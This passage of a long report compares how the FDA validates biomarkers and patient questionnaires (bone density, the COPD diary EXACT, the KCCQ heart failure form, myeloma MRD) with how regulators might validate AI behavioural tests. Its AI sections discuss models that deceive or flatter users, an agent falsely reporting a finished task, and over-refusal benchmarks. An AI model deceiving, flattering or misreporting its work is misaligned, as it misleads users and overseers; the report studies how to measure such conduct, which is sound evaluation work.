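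A surrogate for benefit also cannot reveal a drug's harms. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women. The drug prevented fractures, as its effect on density would have predicted, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. A trial of 500 to 1,000 women would have been much less likely to detect the extra strokes. A good surrogate for fractures allows smaller trials, so the FDA can end up knowing less about safety unless it asks for safety data from more people or over a longer period.

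### How the FDA scales evidence to risk

The FDA asked for very different evidence for GLDH and for hip density, seemingly because the two measures are used differently. Other liver markers may reveal that a GLDH result is misleading. But when hip density is a trial's main endpoint, there may be no fracture count to correct it, and an error could put an ineffective drug on the market for millions of women.

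FNIH made the same argument in its submission. It suggested a density threshold high enough that a trial counting fractures would almost certainly have shown a benefit too. Because of the consequences of a wrong decision, it wanted that probability to be much higher than 95%, "perhaps as high as 99.9%", and estimated that this would take a difference of more than 4 or 5 points. The difference in ARCH was 3.81 points, which would have fallen short even though romosozumab clearly prevented fractures in that trial. With a stricter threshold, fewer ineffective drugs get through, but more of the drugs that work are rejected.

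Under the FDA's 2018 draft guidance on biomarker evidence, reviewers first consider the need for the biomarker and its context of use. They then weigh the benefits of using it against the risks, especially the harm if it were wrong, and ask for more evidence as that harm increases. The agency did not set figures for this principle, such as a minimum *r*².

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) describes the idea more concretely. It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use, then rates the model's risk from two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the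 outcome of a wrong decision would be and how likely that outcome is.

The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in the hospital. The model's prediction alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could die, so the consequence is also high, and the FDA rates the risk as high. In the other, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right volume. An error could lead to patients getting the wrong dose, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

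For a high-risk model, the company has to meet stricter performance criteria and may have to describe the model, its training data and its testing in full. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very little. A company can therefore reduce the evidence it must provide by adding an independent check, without changing the model. By this standard, hip density would presumably be high-risk. GLDH would be closer to the vials, because an error could be fatal but the test has less influence on the decision.

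The FDA leaves the ratings to expert judgment and does not specify how accurate a high-risk model must be. It issued both this guidance and the 2018 one as drafts, and neither binds the agency or the companies. Both call for more evidence when the risk is higher, but the agency and each company negotiate the amount case by case.

The distinction between influence and consequence would be useful for AI evaluations. A regulator could accept modest evidence for a test that only triggers further testing. If a low score alone could allow a model to be released without safeguards, the regulator should want evidence closer to SABRE's, drawn from many AI models instead of many drug trials.

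### Four tiers instead of one decision

The FDA requires more evidence when the risk is higher, but it still either qualifies a biomarker or doesn't. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from the patient advocacy organization Friends of Cancer Research, proposes four levels of recognition instead. Its working group included people from drug companies such as Amgen and Genentech, and from C-Path and FNIH, which applied to qualify GLDH and hip density. These organizations know the process well and would benefit from an easier one.

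They argue against all-or-nothing decisions partly because knowledge about a biomarker usually builds up over years and across several companies' drug programs, yet the FDA formally recognizes nothing until applicants assemble a complete package. Applicants spend heavily in the meantime without knowing whether they are on course. When a company drops a drug, the biomarker data often stay in the company's files, and another company may later have to answer the same questions.

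| Tier | What the applicant shows | What companies could do with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The tool measures its signal accurately and repeatably | Collect data and explore possible endpoints |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The measure is biologically plausible and has early clinical support | Run exploratory analyses and plan further studies |
| 3. Development qualification | The measure is related to the outcome of interest | Select participants or monitor safety in any suitable program; use it for riskier purposes within one program |
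| 4. Full qualification | Strong evidence supports one context of use | Rely on it in any program, including as a surrogate endpoint |

Tier 1 requires only analytical validation, which is evidence that a tool measures its signal accurately and repeatably. The higher tiers also require clinical validation, which is evidence that the signal relates to the outcome of interest. An applicant could enter at whatever tier its evidence supports and stay there. If the FDA had already accepted a biomarker for one company's drug, that would count toward Tier 3.

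Under such a scheme, SABRE might have gained Tier 3 recognition soon after it published its main results in 2019 and 2020. Entera Bio, which had to negotiate its own use of bone density, could then have cited a public decision.

Congress would have to change section 507 to create the tiers, because the law provides for a single determination. Friends of Cancer Research also suggests improvements that the FDA could make without new legislation, such as letting an applicant specify in advance how it expects to extend a context of use and what evidence each extension will require. The FDA already accepts such plans for medical devices, including those with AI software. A similar plan might let the developer of an AI evaluation replace outdated questions without reapplying from the beginning.

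Outsiders could mistake the lower tiers for endorsement. In the fluoride trial, for example, scanners measured spinal bone density reliably, and it was plausible that denser bones would break less, so density would probably have met the requirements of Tiers 1 and 2. The company could then have truthfully told investors and patients that its drug improved an FDA-recognized measure. An AI developer could do the same with a safety test whose scores are repeatable but that nobody has compared with actual harm.

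The white paper partly answers this by limiting each tier to certain uses and specifying that a Tier 1 tool would not be "approved" or "cleared" as a medical device. But people who hear that a regulator has recognized a test may never learn which uses the recognition excludes, and the name of Tier 3, "development qualification", makes confusion with full qualification more likely. A regulator that adopted tiers for AI tests could limit the problem by reserving the word "qualified" for the top tier and requiring developers who advertise a lower tier to state which decisions it does not support.

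## A lung disease symptom diary and what content validity asks of AI behavioral evaluations

Researchers can measure GLDH in a blood sample and bone density with a scanner, but they have to ask patients how breathless they feel, and the answers are only as useful as the questions. Testing whether an AI model tends to deceive people, or to tell them what they want to hear (sycophancy), poses a similar problem because no instrument directly measures either tendency.

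On January 9, 2014, the FDA qualified a symptom diary called the Exacerbations of Chronic Pulmonary Disease Tool (EXACT). It was the first clinical outcome assessment the agency had qualified, according to FDA slides that C-Path (2014) posted. The FDA's internal reviews of EXACT are public, and the reviewers disagreed about how well it worked.

### The concept and the standard

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) narrows the airways, so most patients cough and feel short of breath every day. During a flare-up, or exacerbation, these symptoms stay worse than their usual range for several days. Patients are usually the first to notice a flare-up, and doctors judge its severity largely from what patients tell them. In early 2006, a consortium led by Nancy Kline Leidy of United BioSource Corporation (later Evidera) set out to standardize those reports, with FDA staff taking part.

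The developers first had to define the concept of interest, which is what they wanted to measure, as distinct from the score. The FDA's *DDT COA #000003*, the public record for EXACT, defines it as the symptoms of a bacterial flare-up of chronic bronchitis in a person with COPD. The context of use covers only outpatients. *Study Endpoints and Labeling Development (SEALD) Review* (Papadopoulos, 2013), the FDA's assessment of the diary's content, attributes this to a question about shortness of breath while washing or dressing, which makes little sense for someone in a hospital bed. The qualification also excludes people with asthma or cystic fibrosis, and trials of drugs meant to prevent flare-ups.

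The FDA's *Qualification of Exacerbations of Chronic Pulmonary Disease Tool for Measurement of Symptoms* (2014) calls EXACT a "well-defined and reliable" measure. A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Whether a measure is well defined depends largely on its content validity, which is evidence that its items cover the concept of interest, and only that, for the intended population and use. The FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009), which the agency still lists as final guidance, explains how to show content validity. The agency expects qualitative studies, in practice interviews with patients, in addition to statistics.

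A newer series of four guidance documents covers the same ground more broadly. According to AMCP's *Regulatory NewsBREAK*, a bulletin for managed care pharmacists, the first two concern how to collect representative information from patients and how to find out what matters most to them. The third, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (FDA, 2025), covers how to choose, develop or modify an assessment, and the FDA finalized it in October 2025. The FDA released the fourth, on turning assessments into trial endpoints, as a draft in April 2023 (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA issues last guidance in patient-focused drug development series*).

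### From interviews to fourteen questions

The developers began with 40 patients who had had a flare-up in the previous six months. Of these, 34 took part in four focus groups and six in interviews, alone or in pairs. Eight more patients, who had had a flare-up within the previous ten days, had individual interviews. Interviewers asked how patients had felt the day before they called their doctor, the day of the call and the day after. They let patients describe symptoms in their own words before asking about specific ones. Two researchers then independently labeled the symptoms in each transcript and settled their differences by discussion.

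All of the first 40 patients were white, and so were seven of the next eight. The developers therefore interviewed another 23 patients, 12 of them Black and 11 Hispanic, and looked for symptoms or expressions that the first group had not mentioned.

Interviewing of this kind can stop at saturation, when further patients raise no new concepts. For EXACT, this meant two focus groups and two sets of interviews in a row that produced nothing new. The developers documented saturation in a table showing which groups had mentioned each symptom. Papadopoulos read the transcripts as well as the summaries and found no major theme missing.

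Patients' answers left some questions about content open. Six of the 23 patients in the later interviews mentioned wheezing, compared with four of the first 48. Some of the 23 also had asthma, so the developers attributed the wheezing to asthma and left it out of the diary. That choice is harder to defend for patients who have both diseases. *Understanding and measuring symptoms and health status in asthma COPD overlap* (Nelsen, Gater and colleagues, 2018) reports new interviews with such patients, conducted to check whether EXACT's content suited them.

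The first draft had 23 questions. In cognitive interviews, patients answered the draft questions and explained what they took them to mean. Some did not understand the word "fatigued", so the developers dropped the question that used it. Patients took "anxious" to mean several different emotions and suggested "scared or worried" instead. The developers added the word "today" to every question to keep patients from reporting on the whole week. In the final phase, some of the 35 patients ranked "severely" as worse than "extremely", the reverse of what the developers intended.

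The developers then gave the 23 questions to 410 patients on a handheld device. Of these patients, 222 were having a flare-up and 188 were stable. The developers used Rasch analysis, a statistical model in which each answer depends on how ill the patient is and how ill someone has to be before they are likely to give that question a high answer. They removed nine questions, mostly because the answers did not fit the model. Of the remaining 14, five are about breathlessness, three about the chest, two about cough and mucus, and one each about trouble bringing up mucus, tiredness, sleep and fear. Patients answer every evening, and the total score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse symptoms.

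One of the nine deleted questions was about the color of the patient's mucus. Every group of patients had mentioned a change in color during the interviews, but the answer options did not line up in order of severity. The developers also merged some answers, so "severely", "extremely" and "too breathless to do these" all count the same for breathlessness during housework or outdoor activities. In the FDA's clinical review, *Team Leader Review Memorandum*, Toerner (2013) pointed out that this could hide a large benefit. A patient who goes from being too breathless for housework to being moderately breathless gets the same improvement in score as one who goes from severely to moderately breathless. With both changes, the developers gave up some content to improve the statistical properties of the scores.

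### How well the scores worked

The early statistics were good. Komo, in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, reported a test-retest reliability of 0.77 among 171 stable patients, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions agree, was 0.91.

The developers then examined construct validity, which is evidence that scores relate to other measures as expected for the concept being measured. Scores correlated at 0.64 with an established questionnaire on life with COPD. They had almost no correlation (-0.07) with how much air patients could force out in one second when stable. The developers had expected this because EXACT measures symptoms, not airflow. The average score was 36 for stable patients, and 43, 48 and 55 for patients with mild, moderate and severe flare-ups.

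EXACT also had to be sensitive to change. The average score of patients with a flare-up fell from about 48 to about 40 in ten days as they recovered. The developers compared this change with the results of the other questionnaire about a month after enrollment. EXACT scores fell by an average of 12.0 points in the 93 patients who had improved on that questionnaire, but also by 3.6 points in the 48 who had got worse. The diary separated the groups on average, but a small fall in one patient's score was not enough to conclude that the patient was better.

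The final 14-question version had its first real test in three trials of drugs meant to prevent flare-ups, with 1,581 patients in the analysis. The developers counted a flare-up when a patient's score rose by at least 12 points for two days or 9 points for three. They compared these flare-ups with those that patients received antibiotics, steroids or hospital care for. The diary registered 60 of 137 treated flare-ups in the first trial, 70 of 132 in the second and 26 of 59 in the third, so it missed about half. By Toerner's slightly different count, missing diary entries explain only 25 of 172 misses.

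Toerner worried that the instrument might not measure what its developers intended. Papadopoulos thought the misses were irrelevant to the qualified use, because patients enter a treatment trial after a doctor has diagnosed the flare-up, and the diary only has to track how severe it is. But Komo noted that many of those patients would start the trial with scores close to their normal level, leaving little room for an effective drug to lower them. This objection seems right, because a measure of severity should register most flare-ups that are bad enough to treat.

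The FDA accepted EXACT's content validity but qualified the diary only for phase 2 trials, the smaller ones that come before phase 3. No one had yet used it in a trial that treated flare-ups, or knew how large a drop in the score patients would consider meaningful. As of October 2024, companies had used it as a secondary or exploratory endpoint for three drugs but never as a primary one (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025, *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*).

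### Why statistics cannot repair the wrong content

A diary that asked only about coughing could have done well on most of these tests. Its score would probably be repeatable, rise during flare-ups, fall during recovery and correlate with other COPD questionnaires. Its Cronbach's alpha might be higher than EXACT's, since several questions about the same symptom tend to get similar answers. But patients usually called their doctors because of breathlessness, and a drug that suppressed coughing without helping breathing would look effective on this diary.

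Further analysis of the answers would not reveal the mistake, because they would contain nothing about breathing. The developers could discover it only by going back to patients or by comparing scores with something outside the diary, such as doctor visits.

The same could happen with a sycophancy test made up of 500 arithmetic problems in which the user insists on a wrong answer. The test might rank models consistently, but it would not show whether a model praises a hopeless business plan or encourages a user to stop taking a necessary medicine. A developer could get an excellent score by training a model to reject wrong arithmetic answers, even if the model still flattered people about other subjects.

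### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers justify their benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 for full review.

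| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define what they want to measure | 78.2% |
| Authors offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Authors compare the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Authors compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Authors use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

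Even where papers gave definitions, the reviewers judged 47.8% of them to be contested. This was a particular problem for tests of alignment, such as "harmlessness" tests. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with benchmarks built from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the questions don't show how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

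When two experts assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, which probably include many of the behavioral tests that matter most to a regulator.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used benchmark scores to test validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped benchmarks with similar aims under a shared label. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models more similarly than two that measure different things. They dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models, then compared the remaining 48.

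Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. A regulator who required "a bias benchmark" without naming one could get nearly opposite rankings depending on which one the company chose. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations do not prove the benchmarks are bad, since a label like "bias" may cover several distinct things.

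Their other results are harder to explain that way. In tests of bias, the gender and race versions of the same benchmark agreed more than two different gender benchmarks did. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When the researchers divided benchmarks only by whether another AI model graded the answers, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. Scores on these benchmarks apparently depend partly on the method of testing.

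BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how the wrong content can get into a test. In one item, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model that picks the man could be biased or just poor at reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report with a new commercial model.

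Tests of over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, did much better. Researchers had introduced them because refusal tests couldn't detect excessive caution, and the two kinds of test did produce opposite rankings. One over-refusal test, OR-Bench, agreed far more with others of its kind than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. It probably helps that over-refusal is narrow and easy to define.

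The study's seven safety labels included ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior, but not deception or sycophancy. The study also covered only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, so its results may not carry over to long conversations.

### Building a behavioral test the way EXACT was built

**Defining the concept.** People use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a false claim, praising weak work, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A developer could start with one of these behaviors, for example by measuring how often a model changes a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects without giving a reason. This definition is narrow, but two people could agree on whether the behavior occurred.

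Deception is harder to define, because a false statement may only be a mistake. EXACT's developers faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether wheezing was a symptom of the flare-up or of asthma. A tester could first ask the question in a neutral setting, then count a later false answer as deception only if the model had answered correctly the first time. Bean and colleagues recommend such a separate check whenever a task requires knowledge that the benchmark is not supposed to measure. The check would not prove that the model meant to mislead, but it would remove many simple errors.

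The nearest equivalents to EXACT's patients are the people who use the model or suffer from its behavior. Interviewers could ask them when a model's agreement had led them into a bad decision. Interviews would miss a lot, though, because users who have been flattered may be pleased with the answer, and people who have been deceived often don't know it. Developers would also need records of incidents, and teachers, doctors and programmers to read real conversations in their own fields.

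They could continue until new conversations stopped producing new kinds of sycophancy, then publish a saturation table. As with EXACT, they should check whether the first sample left anyone out, such as people who use the model in other languages. The table would go out of date faster than one for a lung disease. For example, chatbot logs would not include an AI agent falsely reporting that it had finished a task, because a chatbot has no such tasks to report on.

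Testers should check how the model interprets the task. An interviewer can ask a patient what "anxious" means to them. A model will also explain how it understood a question if asked, but its explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Testers can learn more by changing the task. Rewording an item without changing its meaning should make little difference to the response, while changing a relevant fact should alter it. In the sycophancy test, for example, the user's objection should sometimes be correct, because otherwise a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score. Testers should also check whether the model recognizes the scenario as a test or treats it as fiction, in which case a lie by a character is not evidence of deception.

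**Relating scores to other evidence.** Repeated runs would show how much a score varies by chance. The developers could also compare the test with other sycophancy tests, preferably in a different format, because Desai and colleagues found that a shared format can create agreement. They should check that scores do not merely track general ability. To test sensitivity, they could train several versions of one model to flatter users to different degrees and check whether the scores rank them correctly, as EXACT's scores did for mild, moderate and severe flare-ups. These versions must not be trained on the test's items, because a better score might then show only that the model had learned those items.

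**Comparing scores with conduct in deployment.** The FDA's reviewers could compare the EXACT diary with an outside standard, treated flare-ups, and that comparison produced the diary's worst result. For a sycophancy test, raters who didn't know the scores could read a random sample of real conversations and count how often each model gave in to users or flattered them. The comparison would require many models, just as the bone density analysis required many trials. The test's developers would also have to establish how large a difference in scores matters to users in practice. Until they had this evidence, a regulator could do as the FDA did with EXACT and accept the test for exploratory purposes, such as choosing which models to investigate further.

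### Where the analogy with patients fails

Patients' answers about their symptoms are worth collecting because patients have authority over what they feel. If a patient says she is breathless, a normal result on a breathing test doesn't make her wrong. A model's answers to a questionnaire about its honesty would lack this authority, because its developer may have trained it to state that it never deceives users, and a deceptive model could produce the same statement.

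But patient reports are only one of the four types of clinical outcome assessment that the FDA qualifies. *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Qualification Program*, a page of questions and answers, explains when to use the others. Clinicians report outcomes that take clinical judgment to interpret. Other observers, such as parents, report outcomes that show only in daily life when the patient can't report them. In a performance assessment, the patient carries out a defined task. The agency applies the same principles to all four types: content validity, reliability, construct validity and the ability to detect change.

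AI evaluations are closer to these other types. A scenario that gives a model an opportunity to deceive is a performance task, and an expert who reads the transcript to decide whether the model deceived has a role like the clinician's. The developer can show content validity without relying on the model's account of itself. People would still have to say which kinds of deception matter and supply examples, because the model cannot fill that part of the patient's role. The developer would also have to check the raters and, if a rater is another AI model, compare its judgments with those of human experts.

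The other difficulty is that a small change in the prompt can change a model's behavior. EXACT's manual specifies the layout, down to fitting each question and its answers on one screen, and recommends further testing if a company changes the format. A regulator could fix the wording of an AI test in the same way, which would make scores easier to reproduce. But the wording of a diary question affects only what patients report, not how well they breathe. Different instructions can change whether a model deceives anyone, and a regulator cannot fix the prompts people will use after release.

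A score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency. Test developers would have to sample the instructions, users and tools they expect in deployment, and report the average behavior, how much it varies and how bad it gets. They would also have to state the range they covered in the context of use. If the test had included only conversations and a company later gave the model access to a customer's email, the old score would not apply, just as EXACT's score does not apply to a patient admitted to the hospital.

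## Heart failure and myeloma measures accepted product by product

A company can ask the reviewers of its own drug to accept a measure for that product alone, without waiting for the FDA to qualify the measure. Companies used the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ), a form for patients with heart failure, in this way for 14 years before any part of the FDA qualified it. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the FDA has approved a drug based on a measure it has not qualified.

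### One questionnaire, two qualifications

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, so patients tire easily, become short of breath and collect fluid in their legs. John Spertus, a heart researcher in Kansas City, and his colleagues published the KCCQ in 2000. It has 23 questions about the past two weeks and takes four to six minutes on average.

Yang and colleagues traced the use of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire through the FDA's reviews of new drugs. It first appeared in 2003, as an additional measure of whether the heart drug eplerenone worked. Companies also used it for other drugs before the FDA's drug center qualified it in 2020. For ivabradine, tafamidis and dapagliflozin, it was a secondary endpoint, which supports a trial's main result. For sacubitril/valsartan, it was an exploratory endpoint, which mostly suggests questions for later studies.

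Spertus applied to the FDA's drug center and its device center less than a month apart to qualify the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ). The device center qualified it first, on October 24, 2017, according to K&L Gates' *Recent FDA Steps to Advance Medical Device Access and Innovation*, and the KCCQ became the first tool qualified in that center's program. The device center set out its terms in the *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Qualification Decision Summary*, and the drug center set out its own in *Qualification of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire Clinical Summary Score* (2020).

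| | Device center | Drug center |
|---|---|---|
| Application | January 19, 2016 | December 21, 2015 |
| Qualification | October 24, 2017 | April 9, 2020 |
| Time taken | 21 months | 4.3 years |
| Individual scores covered | Symptoms, physical limitations, social limitations, quality of life | Symptoms, physical limitations |
| Summary score covered | Overall score, from all four topics | Clinical score, from symptoms and physical limitations |
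| Permitted role | Secondary endpoint, or part of a composite primary endpoint | None named; companies that want it as a key endpoint must ask the review division |
| Ability to detect change | Shown by two observational studies | Needs further evaluation |

The two centers did not qualify any of the same summary scores. A company testing a drug and an implant for the same patients would therefore have to report a different total for each to stay within both qualifications.

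The two centers also disagreed about whether the KCCQ detects change, which matters in a trial that compares patients before and after treatment. The device center concluded from studies published in 2000 and 2005 that scores respond equally well to improvement and decline. More than two years later, the drug center accepted that the questions covered the right content and that the scores were reliable, but it asked for more evidence on change over time and on how many points a patient's score must move before the patient would consider the difference meaningful.

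The different roles may explain part of the disagreement, because a reviewer can accept more doubt about a score that never decides a trial alone. A composite primary endpoint combines several outcomes, such as deaths, hospital stays and a questionnaire score. The device center worried that patients might report feeling better merely because they had received a device, but it reasoned that the other outcomes would limit the effect of this bias on the result.

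Yang and colleagues say the drug center qualified the KCCQ for "exploratory use", which they quote as the standard wording for all seven clinical outcome assessments qualified by October 2024. The KCCQ statement does not contain the word "exploratory", but the effect is similar for a company planning a large trial. The drug center advises anyone who wants to use the KCCQ as a key endpoint to discuss it with the division reviewing the drug, which companies were already doing before 2020. Device center staff, by contrast, can rely on a qualified tool "without having to reconfirm" that it suits the intended use, according to an earlier statement by the center's director, Jeff Shuren, quoted by RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory professionals.

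The drug center's decision to qualify the KCCQ did not visibly raise its standing. Companies used it as an exploratory endpoint for vericiguat in 2021 and empagliflozin in 2022, and as a secondary endpoint for mavacamten in 2022 and sotagliflozin in 2023. They had already used it both ways before qualification. KCCQ results appear in the labels (the FDA-approved texts that tell doctors what a drug does) of tafamidis, mavacamten and sotagliflozin. The FDA approved tafamidis in 2019, so KCCQ results were in a drug label before the drug center qualified the measure.

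### Seven qualified assessments and eleven medicines

Yang and colleagues searched the FDA's published reviews for all seven qualified assessments and found that three had supported decisions on 11 medicines. Companies used the KCCQ for eight of the medicines and the lung disease diary EXACT for the other three. For one of those three, the company also used E-RS, a diary for patients whose lung disease is stable. No company used any of these assessments as a primary endpoint. The researchers found no use of the other four, which cover depression, asthma, irritable bowel syndrome and lung cancer.

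Even the count of 11 medicines overstates what qualification achieved, because four of the eight heart medicines had used the KCCQ before the drug center qualified it. The FDA reviewed the other seven medicines after it had qualified the relevant measure. The agency has not revised any of the determination letters in light of later use, and Yang and colleagues could not find a clear procedure for turning an assessment qualified as a "measure" into an accepted primary endpoint. The FDA's public list, *Qualified Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA)*, still has the same seven entries.

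Qualification can have little influence on a product review, as happened with the COPD drug aclidinium with formoterol. In 2017 its developer asked the FDA whether it could use one of the qualified diaries as a secondary endpoint. (Yang and colleagues name EXACT in one passage and E-RS in another.) The FDA replied that the diary was best used as an exploratory endpoint for the time being, saying that symptom questionnaires are generally unreliable in patients with moderate to severe disease.

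The labels of the same drug and the other two drugs whose developers used EXACT all include results from the St. George's Respiratory Questionnaire (SGRQ), which the FDA has not qualified. In each case the SGRQ was a secondary endpoint. Patients fill in the SGRQ too, so the FDA's general objection to symptom questionnaires doesn't explain why reviewers gave it a larger role than EXACT. Reviewers may have trusted the SGRQ more because they knew it better.

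Yang and colleagues searched approval documents, so their figures leave out trials still under way and drugs that failed. Companies choose their own endpoints, and some may never have asked to use a qualified assessment. The study came mainly from Genentech, a drug company, and two of its four authors also belonged to the Friends of Cancer Research working group that called for changes to biomarker qualification, so the two publications are not fully independent criticisms. But the search would have found any approved drug that relied on a qualified assessment as its primary endpoint, and it found none.

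### Counting leftover cancer cells

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the cells in bone marrow that make antibodies. For years, companies won accelerated approval of myeloma drugs by showing how many patients responded at least partly to treatment, and for how long. The FDA's draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) explains that this measure no longer separates good drugs from better ones. New drugs produce a response in more than 60 to 70% of patients whose cancer has returned or resisted treatment, and in more than 90% of newly diagnosed patients.

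Suppose a standard treatment works in 92% of patients and a new one in 95%. A trial would need more than 1,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing survival is slow as well, because newly diagnosed patients now typically live for seven to ten years.

Minimal residual disease (MRD) is the few cancer cells that remain after treatment when standard tests no longer find any. A laboratory looks for these cells in a bone marrow sample, using a method that can detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones. A patient below that threshold is "MRD-negative". The FDA's endpoint is the share of patients who are MRD-negative and have also had a complete response, meaning that standard tests find no remaining disease.

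Patients who become MRD-negative do better in the long run. As with bone density, this was not enough to show that a drug's effect on the measure predicts its effect on the outcome, so researchers had to pool many trials. The University of Miami's cancer center and an international team called i2TEAMM each did so. The FDA (2024) listed both as "applicants" in its briefing document for a meeting of its cancer drug advisory committee on April 12, 2024, although the meeting was about the measure and neither group was asking for approval of a drug.

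According to Oncology Nursing News' *FDA's ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval*, the i2TEAMM researchers concluded that a drug's effect on MRD was "reasonably likely" to predict its effect on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. They did not think MRD could replace progression-free survival in phase 3 trials. Their position matches the lower of the two grades of surrogate that Congress created, the one that supports accelerated approval.

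The FDA then ran its own analysis of the data. It removed duplicate trials and counted patients with missing MRD results as if the treatment had not worked for them, which guards against overstating a drug's benefit by leaving out its failures. CancerNetwork's *ODAC Approves MRD End Point in Multiple Myeloma Trials* reports that the agency also listed weaknesses in the data. The trials had used laboratory tests of differing sensitivity, had enrolled different kinds of patients, and had not included CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer.

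The committee voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA’s ODAC Votes 12 to 0 That MRD Is a Viable End* (2024). Its confidence came partly from a recent law that had strengthened the FDA's power to withdraw accelerated approvals. Citeline's *Minimal Residual Disease Gains Max US FDA AdComm Support For Myeloma Trials* reports that speakers repeatedly cited this law. If MRD proved misleading, the agency could take the drug off the market.

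### What the FDA accepted afterwards

In January 2026, 21 months after the vote, the FDA published the draft guidance. Under the draft, companies may use MRD as the primary endpoint for accelerated approval in myeloma, preferably in a randomized trial. The agency will generally require them to confirm later that the drug helps patients. A single trial can support both the accelerated approval and the confirmation if it continues after the MRD analysis to measure progression-free survival and deaths.

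The FDA also set limits that closely resemble a context of use. It considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment and for conditions that precede myeloma, and it doesn't know whether the pooled results apply to CAR T-cell therapy. RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* reports that commenters asked the FDA to add examples of appropriate use and extend the guidance to other blood cancers.

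On August 13, 2026, the FDA gave accelerated approval to iberdomide, Bristol Myers Squibb's myeloma pill, which patients take with two established drugs. The FDA (2026) reported that 41% of 207 patients on the iberdomide combination had an MRD-negative complete response, compared with 21% of 213 patients on a standard combination. A trial can detect a difference that large with fewer than 100 patients per group. Bristol Myers Squibb is still following the patients for progression-free survival.

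The draft guidance goes further than product-specific acceptance, because any company can plan a trial around it. It is still less than qualification, because it does not bind the FDA, whereas section 507 permits any company to use a qualified tool within its context of use. The FDA still encourages each company to discuss its trial with the review division and expects it to justify its target effect size, the timing of its measurements and the laboratory test.

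The laboratory test remains especially tied to the product. Iberdomide's label names a proprietary test from one laboratory, Hematogenix (2026), which announced this as a validation of its work. Although acceptance of the endpoint is general, another company with a different test would have to show that its test is accurate at the same threshold.

This route was also slow. Carl Ola Landgren, who directs the Miami cancer center, began the work behind its analysis in 2009, 15 years before the vote, according to AJMC's *After ODAC, What's Next for MRD Testing in Multiple Myeloma?* Qualification would have required much the same pooled evidence, so there is little reason to think that avoiding the formal program saved much time.

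### What companies gain and lose by going alone

Friends of Cancer Research compares the routes by which a biomarker can gain acceptance. It says the product-specific route lets a company protect its proprietary data and can be faster, because discussion of the measure follows the drug's own schedule. Entera Bio, for instance, received permission to use bone density in its own trials five months before the FDA qualified it for everyone. Another advantage is that reviewers who know the drug, its likely side effects and the trial's other endpoints can judge how far to rely on the measure.

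A company that keeps its evidence to itself retains the benefit of having paid for it. If every measure had to be qualified first, companies might propose fewer new ones.

The drawbacks of accepting a measure product by product fall mostly on people outside the company. Yang and colleagues point out that when a company validates an assessment only within its own drug program, the data stay closely tied to the protected application, so the assessment is of little use elsewhere. FDA reviews reveal how the company used the measure if the drug is approved, but outsiders may learn nothing if it fails. Friends of Cancer Research warns that people may then blame the measure for a failure caused by the trial's design or choice of patients.

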